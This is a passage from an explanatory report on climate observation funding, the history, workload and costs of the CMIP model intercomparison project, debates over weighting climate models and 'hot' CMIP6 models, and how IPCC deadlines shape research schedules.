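Two international bodies try to coordinate these observations. The Global Climate Observing System (GCOS), founded in 1992, lists 55 "essential climate variables", sets requirements for measuring them, and reports about every five years on how well countries are doing. The Global Ocean Observing System (GOOS), which the IOC coordinates, covers the ocean networks. The WMO and other UN bodies sponsor both. Like the WCRP, they can identify which observations are needed but cannot require governments to fund them.

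The data are free, so a country can benefit without contributing. According to the European Commission's *Reinforcing global ocean observation*, 64 countries take part in GOOS, but nine of them fund 90% of the observations. Workshop participants heard that the wind energy industry alone saves more from the EU's climate data service than the whole service costs, but those savings go to electricity companies, not to the agency that has to fund a ship.

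The UN climate convention is not much stronger. Its Article 5 asks countries to cooperate on research and observation. At the COP31 climate conference in November 2026, UNFCCC's *Draft text on SBSTA 65 agenda item 3* (2026) "encouraged" developed countries to help sustain the networks, but named no sum or deadline. Pardikar's *One Glimmer of Hope from COP31* (2026) reports that the final text calls on parties to increase their support for long-term observations, GCOS and GOOS. Officials can quote this when they ask their finance ministries for money, but the ministries can still refuse.

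GCOS's own funding is insecure. Its secretariat may have to close, although the workshop estimated that keeping a minimal version would cost between 200,000 and 1 million Swiss francs a year. Restoring it to the level of its best years would cost 3.5–5 million francs, well below what the TAO buoys cost in 2012.

### Who is paying in 2026

Dwyer and colleagues report that the world has lost half of its tropical moorings in recent years. They also warn about dependence on the United States for much more than moorings. A single American laboratory calibrates greenhouse gas measurements worldwide, and staff and funding cuts have affected the World Ocean Database.

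In June 2026 the US administration announced a large cut to ocean monitoring. The Senate was blocking it in September, according to Euractiv's *Données océanographiques*, and the outcome was uncertain. Other reductions had already taken effect. *Studying this super El Niño could save lives* (Sommer, 2026) reports that US agencies increased their research during the strong El Niño of 2015–16 but are not matching that effort during the record event of 2026. The United States also owes the WMO about 30 million Swiss francs for 2025 and 2026, and the WCRP has lost its US grant.

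The European Union has made the most ambitious attempt to fill the gap with its OceanEye initiative, which aims to supply 35% of the Global Ocean Observing System (GOOS) by 2035, according to Marine Technology News' *EU Funds OceanEye Initiative* (2026). On 23 September the EU and Canada launched an international alliance to support GOOS, with 30 countries and the EU as members. Reuters' *EU and Canada secure €211 million for ocean observation activities* (2026) puts the pledges at €211 million or more, while The Brussels Times' *EU and Canada launch €220m global alliance to track ocean changes* (2026) puts them at almost €220 million. The EU offered €92 million and Canada C$82 million over five years.

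The total includes research ships, sensors and other in-kind contributions as well as cash, so it is difficult to know how much of it is new. Some of the cash is research funding, as the Commission had said in June that it would contribute €62 million through Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme. Yet the Commission also complains that ocean observation depends too much on short-term research funding, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission launches OceanEye to boost ocean observation*. It plans to propose more permanent arrangements in an Ocean Act, due by the end of 2026. The important question for the moorings and floats is whether that law gives particular agencies a duty to maintain them and a regular budget that covers the work and the ships.

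## How CMIP sets common experiments and what it costs modelling centres

Observations show how the climate has changed, but scientists need models to work out how it will respond to more carbon dioxide. The WCRP's main contribution to modelling is its comparison project, CMIP. Forty-nine groups took part in its sixth phase, mostly with funding from their own governments. CMIP is probably the WCRP's most successful attempt to influence research it does not fund. Some climate scientists think it has become too successful because it takes up time that centres need to improve their models.

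### Coupled models and why they were hard to compare

A coupled climate model joins separate models of the atmosphere, ocean, sea ice and land. Each calculates conditions box by box in short time steps, as weather models do. A program called a coupler passes heat, water and the force of the wind between them at regular intervals. A model of the atmosphere alone needs sea temperatures as input, so it cannot predict how the ocean will warm. An Earth system model also includes the carbon cycle, so it can calculate how much carbon dioxide plants and the ocean absorb.

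Before the late 1980s, modelling groups usually designed their own experiments and analysed their own results. If one model warmed twice as much as another, the cause might be the model itself, a different amount of carbon dioxide or a different starting climate, and outsiders seldom had the output they needed to check.

Early comparisons revealed large differences between climate models. In the 1980s, an international project tested the parts of the models that calculate radiation. Under clear skies, their results for infrared radiation differed by 30–70 watts per square metre, according to Durack, Taylor and colleagues in *The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP)*. Doubling carbon dioxide changes the Earth's energy balance by only about 4 watts per square metre. Another project, FANGIO, gave 19 versions of atmospheric models the same change in sea temperature and found that clouds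 were the main reason they disagreed about warming, which no single group could have found from its own model.

### From the first atmospheric comparison to CMIP7

The Atmospheric Model Intercomparison Project (AMIP) began around 1990. Every group simulated 1979–1988 with the same observed sea temperatures and sea ice, and the organisers recommended a carbon dioxide level of 345 parts per million. For many groups it was the first chance to run their model for more than a year.

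They had this chance because the US Department of Energy supplied the computers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, where twelve groups from several countries ran their models. The department also funded a permanent team there, the Program for Climate Model Diagnosis and Intercomparison (PCMDI). Touzé-Peiffer, Barberousse and Le Treut (2020), in *The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project*, credit the WCRP's Joint Scientific Committee with persuading the department to help. Durack and colleagues, several of whom worked at PCMDI, put more weight on the department's own carbon dioxide research. The department's support subsidised the first common experiment, but later phases could not offer the same help to everyone.

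CMIP followed in 1995, after a workshop the previous autumn. Its first phase compared how coupled models simulated a steady present-day climate. In the second, the models simulated carbon dioxide rising by 1% a year, which doubles it in about 70 years. Many of these models needed "flux adjustments", artificial corrections to the heat and water passing between air and sea, to stop their climates drifting, but by the third phase most did not.

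CMIP3 also added projections for the twenty-first century and simulations of the twentieth, which scientists could compare directly with observations. It was the first phase to open its data to anyone with an internet connection. The organisers skipped CMIP4, mainly to match the IPCC's report numbering. CMIP5 added Earth system models and forecasts for the coming decade.

| Phase | Planning began | Experiments | Variables requested | Data, excluding copies |
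|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMIP1 | 1989 | 1 | 32 | About 1 gigabyte |
| AMIP2 | 1993 | 1 | 114 | About 500 gigabytes |
| CMIP1 | 1995 | 1 | 23 | About 1 gigabyte |
| CMIP2 and CMIP2+ | 1997 | 2 | 28 | About 500 gigabytes |
| CMIP3 | 2003 | 12 | 143 | 39 terabytes |
| CMIP5 | 2008 | 37 | 986 | 1.5 petabytes |
| CMIP6 | 2013 | 322 | 2,062 | More than 16 petabytes |

These figures come from Durack and colleagues. A petabyte is a million gigabytes, so the archive grew about 400-fold between CMIP3 and CMIP6. Participation grew much more slowly, so the average centre was doing far more work. AMIP1 began with 27 models and had 31 groups by 1995, CMIP5 had 26 groups and CMIP6 had 49.

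### How an idea becomes a common experiment

Scientists with a shared question, such as how clouds, ice sheets or volcanic eruptions affect climate, usually start by organising their own model intercomparison project (MIP). For CMIP6, the CMIP Panel, a small group of scientists under the Working Group on Coupled Modelling, put out an open call for proposals in April 2014. It reviewed revised versions the following year and gave priority to those that addressed the WCRP's Grand Challenges. It could approve a MIP only if at least eight modelling groups had committed to running the experiments. Because the panel has no money, it makes sense to check before a project begins that modelling groups will do the work.

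The panel initially endorsed 21 MIPs. Others joined later, including one that used the drop in emissions during the COVID-19 lockdowns. A centre could take part in any of them, or none, as long as it completed a small compulsory set known as the DECK:

- a long control run with conditions fixed at those of 1850;
- a repeat of the AMIP experiment, with observed sea temperatures;
- a run in which carbon dioxide rises by 1% a year;
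- a run in which carbon dioxide suddenly quadruples.

Centres also had to simulate the period 1850–2014. Most would have run these experiments anyway while developing a model, so the entry requirement was easier to accept.

The sudden quadrupling is unrealistic but useful for estimating equilibrium climate sensitivity, the long-run warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. In a simple approximation,

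$$N = F - \lambda T.$$

Here $N$ is the extra heat entering the planet, $F$ is the initial imbalance from the added carbon dioxide, $T$ is the warming so far, and $\lambda$ measures how strongly that warming restores the balance. Suppose $F$ is 8 watts per square metre and $N$ has fallen to 2 after 5°C of warming. Then $\lambda = (8-2)/5 = 1.2$, and the balance returns at $8/1.2 \approx 6.7$°C. Each doubling of carbon dioxide has roughly the same effect, so the climate sensitivity is about half of this, or 3.3°C. Because every centre quadruples carbon dioxide in the same way, researchers can compare the results directly.

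Simulations of the past need more preparation. Specialist groups compile "forcing" data, which describe changes in greenhouse gases, air pollution, land use, sunlight and volcanic eruptions. If each centre compiled its own history of eruptions, for example, scientists could mistake differences in the eruption data for differences between the models.

### File standards and the shared archive

By 1997 the archives held tens of thousands of files in many formats. Since CMIP3, centres have had to follow a common standard, the Climate and Forecast conventions. Each file holds one variable under a fixed name, such as "pr" for precipitation, and records which model and experiment produced it. An analyst can therefore run the same program on every model's output. PCMDI wrote software to help centres convert their files.

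PCMDI distributed all the data until CMIP5, when the volume became too great. The Earth System Grid Federation, a network of about 30 data centres, now shares the work. The CMIP6 data total 27.5 petabytes, including copies kept at several sites. Many separately funded groups maintain the network, and as of April 2026 the WCRP had no formal agreement with it, though the committee decided that month to pursue one.

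### Why centres take part

The modelling centres help to make CMIP's rules, which is its strongest protection against losing their support. Their representatives sit on the working group, and before each new phase the organisers ask the centres whether they want one. Durack and colleagues say that CMIP would end if the centres stopped believing it was worth the effort.

Centres also gain from taking part. Hundreds of outside scientists examine their models and find errors at no charge. Centres share the work of designing experiments and preparing forcing data, and they can influence the standards that everyone else uses. Prestige is another reason to take part. Touzé-Peiffer and colleagues describe each phase as an international rendezvous for which every major group wanted its latest model ready. A centre that stays away is missing from much of the research that the IPCC assesses.

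Access to data is probably not the main reason centres contribute to CMIP, because the data are open. American groups contributed about 1 petabyte to CMIP6 and gained access to about 15, according to *Trump cuts threaten US role in global climate modeling* (Harvey, 2026), but a country could download the same data without contributing. If access were the main reason, more centres would presumably leave the work to others.

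There are limits to what centres will do voluntarily. CMIP2+ called for much more detailed output from experiments they had already run, and only 12 complete sets arrived. In CMIP5, many centres felt obliged to run every experiment, and the work blocked other research. Partly in response, CMIP6 let centres choose from a set of optional experiments.

### What CMIP6 cost

*The computational and energy cost of simulation and storage for climate science* (Acosta, Palomas and colleagues, 2024) provides the best measurements of the computing resources used. It collected figures from 14 institutions, most of them European, for 33 of the 124 model configurations in CMIP6. Together they simulated almost 500,000 years. The estimated carbon footprint was 1,692 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, or about 120 tonnes per institution. This total is modest for a project of such importance, although it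 excludes most other centres.

Delays varied much more, from none at some institutions to others where queueing added as much as 78% to the running time. Passing information between the parts of a model typically took another 5–15% of the computing resources. Some centres could not supply all the figures because their staff were busy running the simulations.

These statistics do not include staff time, which is harder to measure. Staff have to set up each experiment, check the results, convert the files and document the model. The work goes on for years. Centres published the first CMIP6 data in May 2018 and were still adding about 2 petabytes a year in 2024, while already preparing for the next phase. Dunne, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *An evolving Coupled Model Intercomparison Project phase 7 (CMIP7) and Fast Track*, acknowledge that the modelling centres carry most of the burden,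 while the scientists who analyse the data get the credit for the papers. This admission is significant because Dunne and several of his co-authors help to run CMIP.

The computing needed for each simulation is still rising. Halving the horizontal distance between grid points quadruples their number and usually halves the time step, so the model needs about eight times as much computing. Adding chemistry or ice sheets requires still more. CMIP (2026) now wants centres to report their computing use routinely, so that planners can ask which experiments are worth running.

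### Whether CMIP holds back better models

In 2017 a WCRP advisory council counted 67 modelling projects across the programme and found that only a small fraction dealt with developing models. The count covers work the WCRP coordinated, so it doesn't measure how much development the centres did in-house, where most of it takes place, or whether they would have done more without CMIP. Slingo and colleagues heard that the priority given to CMIP may have harmed model development and seasonal prediction, but their review also called CMIP one of the WCRP's great successes.

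Touzé-Peiffer and colleagues offer more direct evidence from 280 papers that used CMIP5 results, published in six leading journals. In 98 of them, the researchers tried to explain why models behaved as they did, but none looked in detail at the formulas inside the models. Most of these researchers had not built the models and treated them as black boxes. AMIP's founders had hoped that modellers would learn what to fix from comparisons, but on this evidence that seldom happened. However, none of the six journals specialises in model development, so the sample probably missed some papers in which modellers did use CMIP results to improve their models.

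Touzé-Peiffer and colleagues also argue that CMIP made climate science more efficient without necessarily making it more effective. Centres duplicate much less work when producing and sharing simulations, but they concentrate on large global models and give less attention to simpler ones, which can be better for understanding a particular process. This criticism is persuasive, especially because two of the three authors worked at a French institute that takes part in CMIP.

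The claim that CMIP makes models more alike has less support. Many models share code and ideas, which matters when scientists decide how much weight to give each one. But centres would have good reasons to borrow code even without CMIP, since a new ocean model takes years to write. The philosophers Johannes Lenhard and Eric Winsberg predicted in 2010 that models would keep disagreeing, because their parts interact in such complicated ways that comparisons rarely reveal the cause of an error. CMIP has probably done more to standardise the kind of model that centres build than the results those models produce.

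### What changes in CMIP7

CMIP's organisers accept much of the complaint about workload. Dunne and colleagues report that requests from many separate MIPs in CMIP6 came to look like one enormous demand, and that centres rushed to finish everything in time for the IPCC. In CMIP7, most MIPs can therefore keep their own timetables. The panel has selected a smaller group of optional experiments, the Assessment Fast Track, that are most useful for the next IPCC report and for climate services.

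The compulsory set has nevertheless grown and now formally includes the historical simulation and three additional atmosphere-only runs. The organisers also recommend running the quadrupled carbon dioxide experiment for 300 years instead of 150, because the shorter run gives a less reliable estimate of climate sensitivity. Centres with suitable models can start from carbon dioxide emissions and let the model calculate how much stays in the air. In CMIP6, concentrations calculated this way were between 15 parts per million too low and 20 too high by 2014.

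CMIP has also had full-time staff since WCRP secured a project office in 2020. A new system will evaluate models automatically as centres publish their data. In April 2026 WCRP reported that the first CMIP7 simulations had started and that the coupled modelling group was launching a forum on model development. The forum is a response to the 2018 criticism, but, like CMIP, it cannot require centres to hire developers.

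### Proposals to replace or split CMIP

Bjorn Stevens of the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology in Hamburg is among the best-known critics of the present arrangement. Dunne and colleagues cite him and others as arguing that a more sustained system could serve climate assessments and services better than CMIP does. Under such a system, operational agencies would update projections regularly, much as weather services update forecasts, and research centres could concentrate on new questions.

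This would suit routine projections well, because they need reliability more than originality. But it would require a handover from research to operations, like the one that went wrong with the TAO buoys. Dunne and colleagues say that no modelling centre or country yet has the capabilities and infrastructure for it. The groups that prepare forcing data also lack long-term funding, though the EU's Copernicus climate service has offered a contract to extend the historical data. In April 2026 CMIP's leaders were still asking who would govern a sustained service.

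A more radical proposal is to concentrate resources in a few international centres with very powerful computers. These would run models with boxes only a few kilometres wide, so they could simulate large storm clouds directly. Fifty years after GATE, ordinary climate models still have to parameterise these clouds. Tim Palmer and Stevens argued in 2019 for higher resolution and a new approach to parameterisation that includes random variation. Countries could share the cost, as European governments already do for weather forecasting at ECMWF.

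Cost is still a serious obstacle to replacing CMIP this way. The European Union's Destination Earth programme is building a kilometre-scale model, which CMIP estimates costs roughly €25,000 in computing per simulated year. At that price, one simulation of 1850–2021 would cost about €4.3 million and a 300-year run €7.5 million, and CMIP needs many such runs from many models.

Relying on a few centres would also leave scientists with fewer independent models to compare. Brasseur, Stammer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Climate science for 2050* that models are so complex that it is hard to know when one is right for the wrong reasons. Kilometre-scale centres are therefore best justified as an addition to CMIP, for studying clouds and extreme weather. The proposed operational service would do more to reduce the burden on research centres.

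### American participation in 2026

Four American groups normally take part in CMIP, but in March 2026 Harvey found that none could be sure of taking part as before. NOAA's Geophysical Fluid Dynamics Laboratory planned to continue, but NOAA had lost more than 2,000 employees in 2025, including some of the modelling experts who would have helped. NASA said its scientists would be represented, although the White House was withholding money for the agency's science missions.

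The National Center for Atmospheric Research in Colorado was operating as normal while it waited for instructions. The White House had announced plans in December 2025 to dismantle the centre, and the National Science Foundation was transferring the centre's supercomputing facility to another operator. It was unclear whether the Department of Energy would take part.

John Dunne, who works at the NOAA laboratory and co-chairs the CMIP Panel, warned that in the worst case CMIP7 might not improve on CMIP6. That seems unlikely if only one or two American groups drop out, since most of the 49 groups in CMIP6 were from elsewhere. The Department of Energy would be harder to replace. It provided AMIP's computers, and it still helps set CMIP's data standards and runs one of the few sites with a global collection of the output. Other sites have copies of much of the data, but CMIP also relies on the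 department's staff to maintain the standards and software that make the files comparable. Paul Durack, who led the history of CMIP, is a former member of that staff and now works for a government department in Western Australia.

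## Whether all climate models should count equally

CMIP accepts results from any modelling centre that completes the compulsory experiments. Most researchers who use the archive combine the models by taking a plain average, which gives each model equal weight. Climate scientists call this "model democracy". Knutti (2010), in *The end of model democracy?*, traces the phrase to a 2006 IPCC meeting, where Vladimir Kattsov was already talking about the end of the practice.

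For most of CMIP's history, the plain average of the models gave fairly sensible estimates of future warming. That changed with CMIP6, in which about a fifth of the models simulated far more warming than other evidence supported.

### Why equal votes suit a voluntary project

Averaging climate models partly cancels their errors, so the average often matches the observed climate better than most single models do. Even a poor model can improve a forecast if the other models are overconfident.

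Equal weighting also suits an organiser that relies on volunteers. If CMIP ranked the models, it would imply that some governments had paid for a bad one, and their centres would have less reason to take part in the next phase. Knutti, Sedláček and colleagues (2017), in *A climate model projection weighting scheme accounting for performance and interdependence*, mention this "political element", noting that some people consider it inappropriate to drop models from an international assessment. They also give a technical reason. Scientists don't agree on how to turn a model's match with observations into a weight, and this would be a problem even for an organiser with more power.

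Giving every model equal weight makes sense if the models are reasonably independent, equally plausible and scattered around the truth, and if their spread represents the real uncertainty. Knutti and his co-authors think that, strictly speaking, none of these conditions holds. Nobody chose the models as a sample. Each centre usually submits its best model, tuned to much the same observations as the others, and no centre sets out to build an extreme one. Knutti also suspects some social pressure, since it is more comfortable to have a result near the middle of the range for a quantity that nobody can measure directly.

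### Models that share code

A second newspaper's weather forecast adds little information if it comes from the same computer model as the first. Knutti applies this reasoning to CMIP3, which had about 25 models. Studies of the models' errors suggested that they behaved like only five to ten independent models.

Some centres submit several versions of one model. In CMIP6, for example, EC-Earth3-Veg is EC-Earth3 with interactive vegetation added, and a plain average counts both. Centres also borrow model components from each other. *Developing Guidelines for working with Multi-Model Ensembles in CMIP* (Katzenberger, Pérez-Carrasquilla et al., 2026) reports that six models, three American and one each from Canada, Britain and Norway, use the same scheme for calculating how radiation passes through clouds. A flaw in that scheme may produce the same error in all six.

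In 2013 Knutti and two colleagues published a family tree that grouped the CMIP5 models by how similar their simulated climates were. Kuma and colleagues drew another in 2023 from the models' development history, and traced much of the field back to a few early atmospheric models. Models with different code may produce similar climates because both are accurate, so the two approaches can disagree. Some researchers would prefer to compare the code itself, but licences and different programming languages make this difficult. Researchers still have no agreed definition of an independent model.

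The other technical objection to weighting models equally is that some match observations much worse than others. Some simulated almost no September Arctic sea ice at the time of the 2017 study, while others projected more in 2100 than satellites had already observed. Neither kind is much use for estimating when the ice will disappear.

### A formula for weighting models

Knutti and colleagues proposed a formula that deals with both objections. The weight of model $i$ is

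$$w_i = \frac{e^{-D_i^2/\sigma_D^2}}{1+\sum_{j\neq i} e^{-S_{ij}^2/\sigma_S^2}}$$

- $D_i$ is the distance between model $i$ and the observations. A larger distance makes the top of the fraction smaller.
- $S_{ij}$ is the distance between models $i$ and $j$. Each close neighbour adds almost 1 to the bottom of the fraction, so two identical models get half a vote each.
- $\sigma_D$ sets how severely the formula penalises a poor match with observations.
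- $\sigma_S$ sets how close two models must be to count as near-copies.

The researcher then divides each weight by the total, so that the weights add up to 1.

Suppose models A and B are near-copies that both predict 4.5°C of warming, while C is unrelated and predicts 3°C. Their unweighted average is 4°C. Let both $\sigma$ values be 0.5, the distance between A and B be 0.1, and the distance from C to each of them be 1. If all three match observations equally well, A and B each get about a quarter of the total weight and C gets almost half, which lowers the average to 3.8°C.

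Now suppose that C also matches observations slightly better, with $D = 0.5$ against 0.6 for A and B. Before the final division, the weights are

$$w_A = w_B = \frac{e^{-1.44}}{1+0.96+0.02} \approx 0.12, \qquad w_C = \frac{e^{-1}}{1+0.02+0.02} \approx 0.35.$$

A and B end up with 20% each and C with 60%, and the average falls to 3.6°C.

The result depends heavily on $\sigma_D$. A very large value gives every independent model nearly the same weight, and a very small one gives nearly all the weight to one or two models. To choose a value, Knutti and colleagues treated each model in turn as the real world and used the others to predict its future. They required the 90% ranges to contain the right answer about 90% of the time, which ruled out values below 0.37. Near-copies among the models had made this test too easy, and keeping only one model per institution raised the minimum to 0.57 and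 widened the ranges by about 20%.

The weighted models projected a nearly ice-free Arctic in September by 2100 under a medium-emissions scenario, with estimates ranging from zero to about 4 million square kilometres of ice. The unweighted range was too wide to support any conclusion. Weighting raised the projected warming of the central Arctic by up to 2°C, so it does not always make projections milder.

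### Estimating climate sensitivity without a vote

The dispute over CMIP6 is mainly about equilibrium climate sensitivity, the long-run warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. By convention, this measure excludes the effect of slow changes in the ice sheets. In 1979 a panel led by Jule Charney, who had done much to plan GARP, estimated the sensitivity at 1.5–4.5°C. The IPCC gave the same range in 2013 and judged that there was at least a 66% chance that the true value was inside it.

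A WCRP workshop in 2015 led to a new attempt, under one of the programme's Grand Challenges. Sherwood, Webb and colleagues (2020), in *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence*, deliberately avoided using the spread of CMIP models as their estimate. They combined three kinds of evidence:

- studies of the individual processes that increase or reduce warming, particularly changes in clouds;
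- the warming measured since the nineteenth century;
- temperatures in the distant past, including the last ice age and a warm period about three million years ago.

For each possible sensitivity, they asked how likely scientists would have been to find each piece of evidence if that value were correct, then multiplied the probabilities. Suppose the measured warming is half as likely with a sensitivity of 5°C as with 3°C, and the ice-age evidence is a quarter as likely. Together, they reduce the plausibility of 5°C relative to 3°C to an eighth of what it was before. This method, called Bayes's rule, also requires a starting assumption about which values are plausible.

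The measured warming does little to rule out a high climate sensitivity, because air pollution may have offset much of the effect of greenhouse gases. The strongest evidence against a sensitivity above 4.5°C is how much the Earth cooled in the last ice age. A sensitivity of 1.5°C or less would require serious errors in all three kinds of evidence.

Sherwood and his co-authors gave a 66% range of 2.6–4.1°C and a 90% range of 2.2–4.9°C. Most of the improvement on the IPCC's 2013 estimate came from raising the lower end. A different starting assumption moved the 66% range to 2.7–4.6°C, so the upper end is less secure.

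Multiplying is only valid if the three kinds of evidence are independent, which is in some doubt. Models do not fully reproduce the recent pattern of warming in the Pacific. If they are also wrong about the long-term pattern, the error would affect both the process studies and the interpretation of measured warming. The team's preliminary calculation suggested that the effect would be modest. The team also still needed climate models to interpret much of the evidence, although it did not treat the number of models that agreed on a result as evidence.

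### The hot models of CMIP6

While Sherwood and colleagues were narrowing the range, the models were spreading further apart.

| Source | Climate sensitivity (°C) | What the range covers |
|---|---|---|
| CMIP5 | 2.1–4.7 | Lowest to highest model |
| CMIP6 | 1.8–5.6 | Lowest to highest model |
| IPCC, 2013 | 1.5–4.5 | At least a 66% chance |
| Sherwood and colleagues | 2.6–4.1 | A 66% chance |
| IPCC, 2021 | 2.5–4.0 | At least a 66% chance |

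Zeke Hausfather and several other climate scientists described the consequences in a 2022 comment in *Nature* and in Carbon Brief's *How climate scientists should handle 'hot models'* (2022). More than a quarter of the CMIP6 models had a higher climate sensitivity than any in CMIP5. Many of the hottest models reproduced past temperatures poorly, and those tested on the last ice age simulated it poorly too.

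The IPCC's sixth report therefore stopped using the plain average for global temperature. It averaged the results of three studies that had weighted the CMIP6 models by how well they matched observed warming, then combined this average with an emulator, a simple model that imitates the complex ones, set to the best estimate of sensitivity. The resulting projections for 2100 were 0.2–0.7°C lower than the plain average, depending on the emissions scenario. Measured from 2015–2020, that is 15–29% less warming.

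The report also presented many impacts by warming level instead of by date. To study a world 2°C warmer, a researcher takes each model's results from around the time it reaches 2°C. A hot model reaches 2°C early, but its results can still be useful for studying rainfall or heatwaves at that temperature. This method doesn't show when a city should expect those conditions, and some impacts also depend on how fast the warming happens.

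The IPCC provided its adjusted projections only as global averages of temperature and sea level. Researchers who needed local rainfall and daily temperatures, for example to study harvests in one region, had to go back to the raw CMIP6 output, and many treated every model equally. Hausfather and his co-authors warned that this was already producing many studies that exaggerated the likelihood of severe impacts, although their Carbon Brief article gives no count. Climate Foresight's *The “hot model” problem* gives the example of a study that projected a mass extinction in the oceans after about 18°C of warming by 2300.

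Their simplest remedy was to screen the models by transient climate response, the warming when carbon dioxide doubles in an experiment that raises it by 1% a year. Keeping only the models between 1.4 and 2.2°C discarded 40% of them and closely reproduced the IPCC's global projections. Screening by equilibrium sensitivity worked about as well but discarded 60%.

According to BloombergQuint's *Why Are Some Climate Models Running Red Hot?*, the *Nature* authors worried that nobody was responsible for spreading such advice. This is a predictable weakness of an open archive, because the WCRP has some influence over the centres that supply data but little over the people who download it. Other bodies have partly filled the gap. The US Geological Survey, for example, has written its own guidance on choosing models, aimed at scientists who advise natural resource managers.

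### Objections to weighting

A model's rank depends on what the researcher measures. Knutti points out that a model with a realistic Indian monsoon is not necessarily a good guide to Arctic sea ice. *To What Extent Does Discounting 'Hot' Climate Models Improve the Predictive Skill* examines whether weighting models by their past global temperatures also improves predictions of other quantities, such as rainfall, and its abstract opens with "It depends." Future drought in the American Southwest, for instance, is very uncertain but has little to do with a model's sensitivity, so screening models by temperature may exclude useful ones.

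The centres may more readily accept weights that change with the question. Knutti and colleagues suggest asking which models are adequate for predicting a particular thing, rather than which model is best. A centre that specialises in monsoons can then do badly on sea ice without losing its standing.

It is harder to know whether a model that matches the past well will also match the future. Forecasters can check a weather forecast the next day, but nobody can check a projection for 2100 in time to use the result. Modelling centres also tune their models to some of the observations that researchers later use to judge them. A model that is very sensitive to greenhouse gases can match twentieth-century temperatures if it also simulates strong cooling from air pollution, and it may then warm too much as the air gets cleaner. Evidence from the last ice age is valuable partly because centres have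 had less opportunity to tune their models to it.

Hot models are also useful for studying severe risks. The IPCC's wider range for sensitivity goes up to 5°C and leaves a small chance of a higher value. A government planning flood defences may reasonably want to know what would happen in that case. Knutti adds that if scientists favour models whose results agree, modelling centres may converge on similar results without understanding the climate any better. He also argues that scientists can learn more from an extreme model's failure than from another result near the middle.

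These are good reasons to avoid very fine or aggressive weights and to publish the unweighted results as well. They are much less convincing as a defence of counting all models equally, since a plain average gives more weight to centres that happened to submit more versions. Hausfather and his co-authors suggest a sensible compromise: using the screened models for likely outcomes and the hot ones separately for extreme risks.

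### New evidence against the least sensitive models

More recent research has cast doubt on the models that project the least warming. The Earth's energy imbalance is the difference between the sunlight the planet absorbs and the heat it radiates to space. Measurements from CERES, an American satellite mission, show that it has grown since 2001. *Observed trend in Earth energy imbalance may provide a constraint* (Myhre, Hodnebrog and colleagues, 2025) compared the satellite record up to 2023 with the CMIP6 models.

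The total imbalance revealed little about sensitivity, so the researchers examined its two parts. As the planet warms, it radiates more heat, but it also absorbs more sunlight because it has less snow and ice and, in many models, less reflective cloud. Satellites recorded strong trends in both, but models with a sensitivity below 2.5°C produced only weak ones. These two errors have opposite effects on the total, so they can partly cancel out. Such a model could match the observed increase in absorbed sunlight only if scientists had underestimated the warming effect of cleaner air by at least half.

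Every model with a sensitivity of 2.93°C or lower fell outside the satellite range. Myhre and colleagues conclude only that values around 2.5°C are unlikely, although the result, taken literally, would rule out almost everything below the IPCC's best estimate of 3°C. Their results also do not vindicate the hot models, whose trends varied widely.

Caution is also needed because, if nearly all models lack the same process, a very sensitive one could come closest to satellite measurements of Earth's energy imbalance for the wrong reason. Live Science's *Earth's energy imbalance is much more extreme than climate models show* reports that a 2026 study led by Seiji Yukimoto of Japan's Meteorological Research Institute found that models consistently underestimate the growth of the imbalance. The cause is unclear, though the team suspects the way models represent the effect of pollution particles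 on clouds.

### What CMIP7 advises users

On its guidance page for users of CMIP7 data, CMIP warns that some parts of the archive may contain larger errors than others and directs users to the Rapid Evaluation Framework, the new system for testing models automatically. The page has no rule for weighting models or excluding hot ones. Several parts of it were still unfinished in early 2026, which may explain the omission, but the omission also fits CMIP's position, since the centres can accept test scores much more easily than an official ranking.

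Katzenberger and colleagues give more detailed advice in guidelines from Fresh Eyes on CMIP, a group made up mainly of early-career researchers. They recommend that researchers report how all available models perform before ranking or weighting any of them, and choose measures relevant to their own question. They propose using at least five models, because several studies found that errors fall quickly up to about that number and slowly afterwards. Five versions of the same model would not be enough. Since CMIP6, CMIP has made overlaps between models easier to find by requiring centres to document how they built them.

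## How IPCC deadlines shape the research calendar

The IPCC is the best-known user of CMIP's results. Its 195 member governments ask volunteer scientists to review the state of knowledge every five to eight years. The IPCC assesses published research and, according to an IPCC newsletter for researchers, does none of its own. The WCRP helps scientists plan new research but has no part in deciding the IPCC's conclusions.

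Durack and colleagues note that people use the names "CMIP" and "IPCC" interchangeably, although the two are independent. The confusion is understandable because the IPCC strongly influences CMIP's timetable. It cannot order simulations, but it sets a cutoff date for the papers its authors will consider, and modelling centres plan years of work around that date.

### Working back from a report

Each assessment cycle produces three main reports and a synthesis. Working Group I covers physical science, Working Group II covers impacts and adaptation, and Working Group III covers ways to limit climate change. CMIP matters most to Working Group I, and the steps that lead to its report are easiest to follow in reverse:

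1. Governments approve the report's summary line by line.
2. Over the previous two or three years, the authors write several drafts, and outside experts and governments comment on them.
3. Journals must accept a paper by the literature cut-off, or the authors cannot use it.
4. Researchers need to submit their papers months before the cut-off to leave time for peer review.
5. Before researchers can analyse an experiment, modelling centres have to run it and publish the output.
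6. Before the centres can run it, specialist groups have to supply the forcing data.
7. For projections, those groups need emission scenarios, which describe how much greenhouse gas and pollution people might release.

If governments keep to their approval date, a delay at any step leaves less time for the work that follows. The 2001 report is an early example. The IPCC then produced its own emission scenarios but approved them only in 2000. According to Touzé-Peiffer and colleagues, most modelling groups had time to run just two of the 40. The WCRP's coupled modelling group later made scenarios part of CMIP3 and started that phase early enough for the 2007 report.

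### How late data squeezed the sixth assessment

| Step | AR6 and CMIP6 | AR7 and CMIP7 |
|---|---|---|
| CMIP chooses the experiments | 2014–2015 | September 2023 to March 2024 (Fast Track) |
| Centres publish the first output | May 2018 | Mid-2026 |
| Experts review Working Group I's first draft | April–June 2019 | August–October 2026 |
| Literature cut-off for Working Group I | 31 January 2021 | No final date |
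| Governments approve Working Group I's report | August 2021 | April or May 2028 proposed |

Researchers had 32 months between the first CMIP6 output and the cut-off, but much less time for projections, because centres could not run them until the scenario data arrived. In a survey of 318 people who had worked on CMIP6 or used its results, 45% were dissatisfied with how late the forcing data arrived. O'Rourke (2022), in *CMIP6 Community Survey Outcomes*, lists this as the most common complaint and adds that delays to the scenario data caused particular trouble with the AR6 deadline. The schedule would have been even tighter if the pandemic had not led the IPCC to postpone its cut-off and approval dates by about four months.

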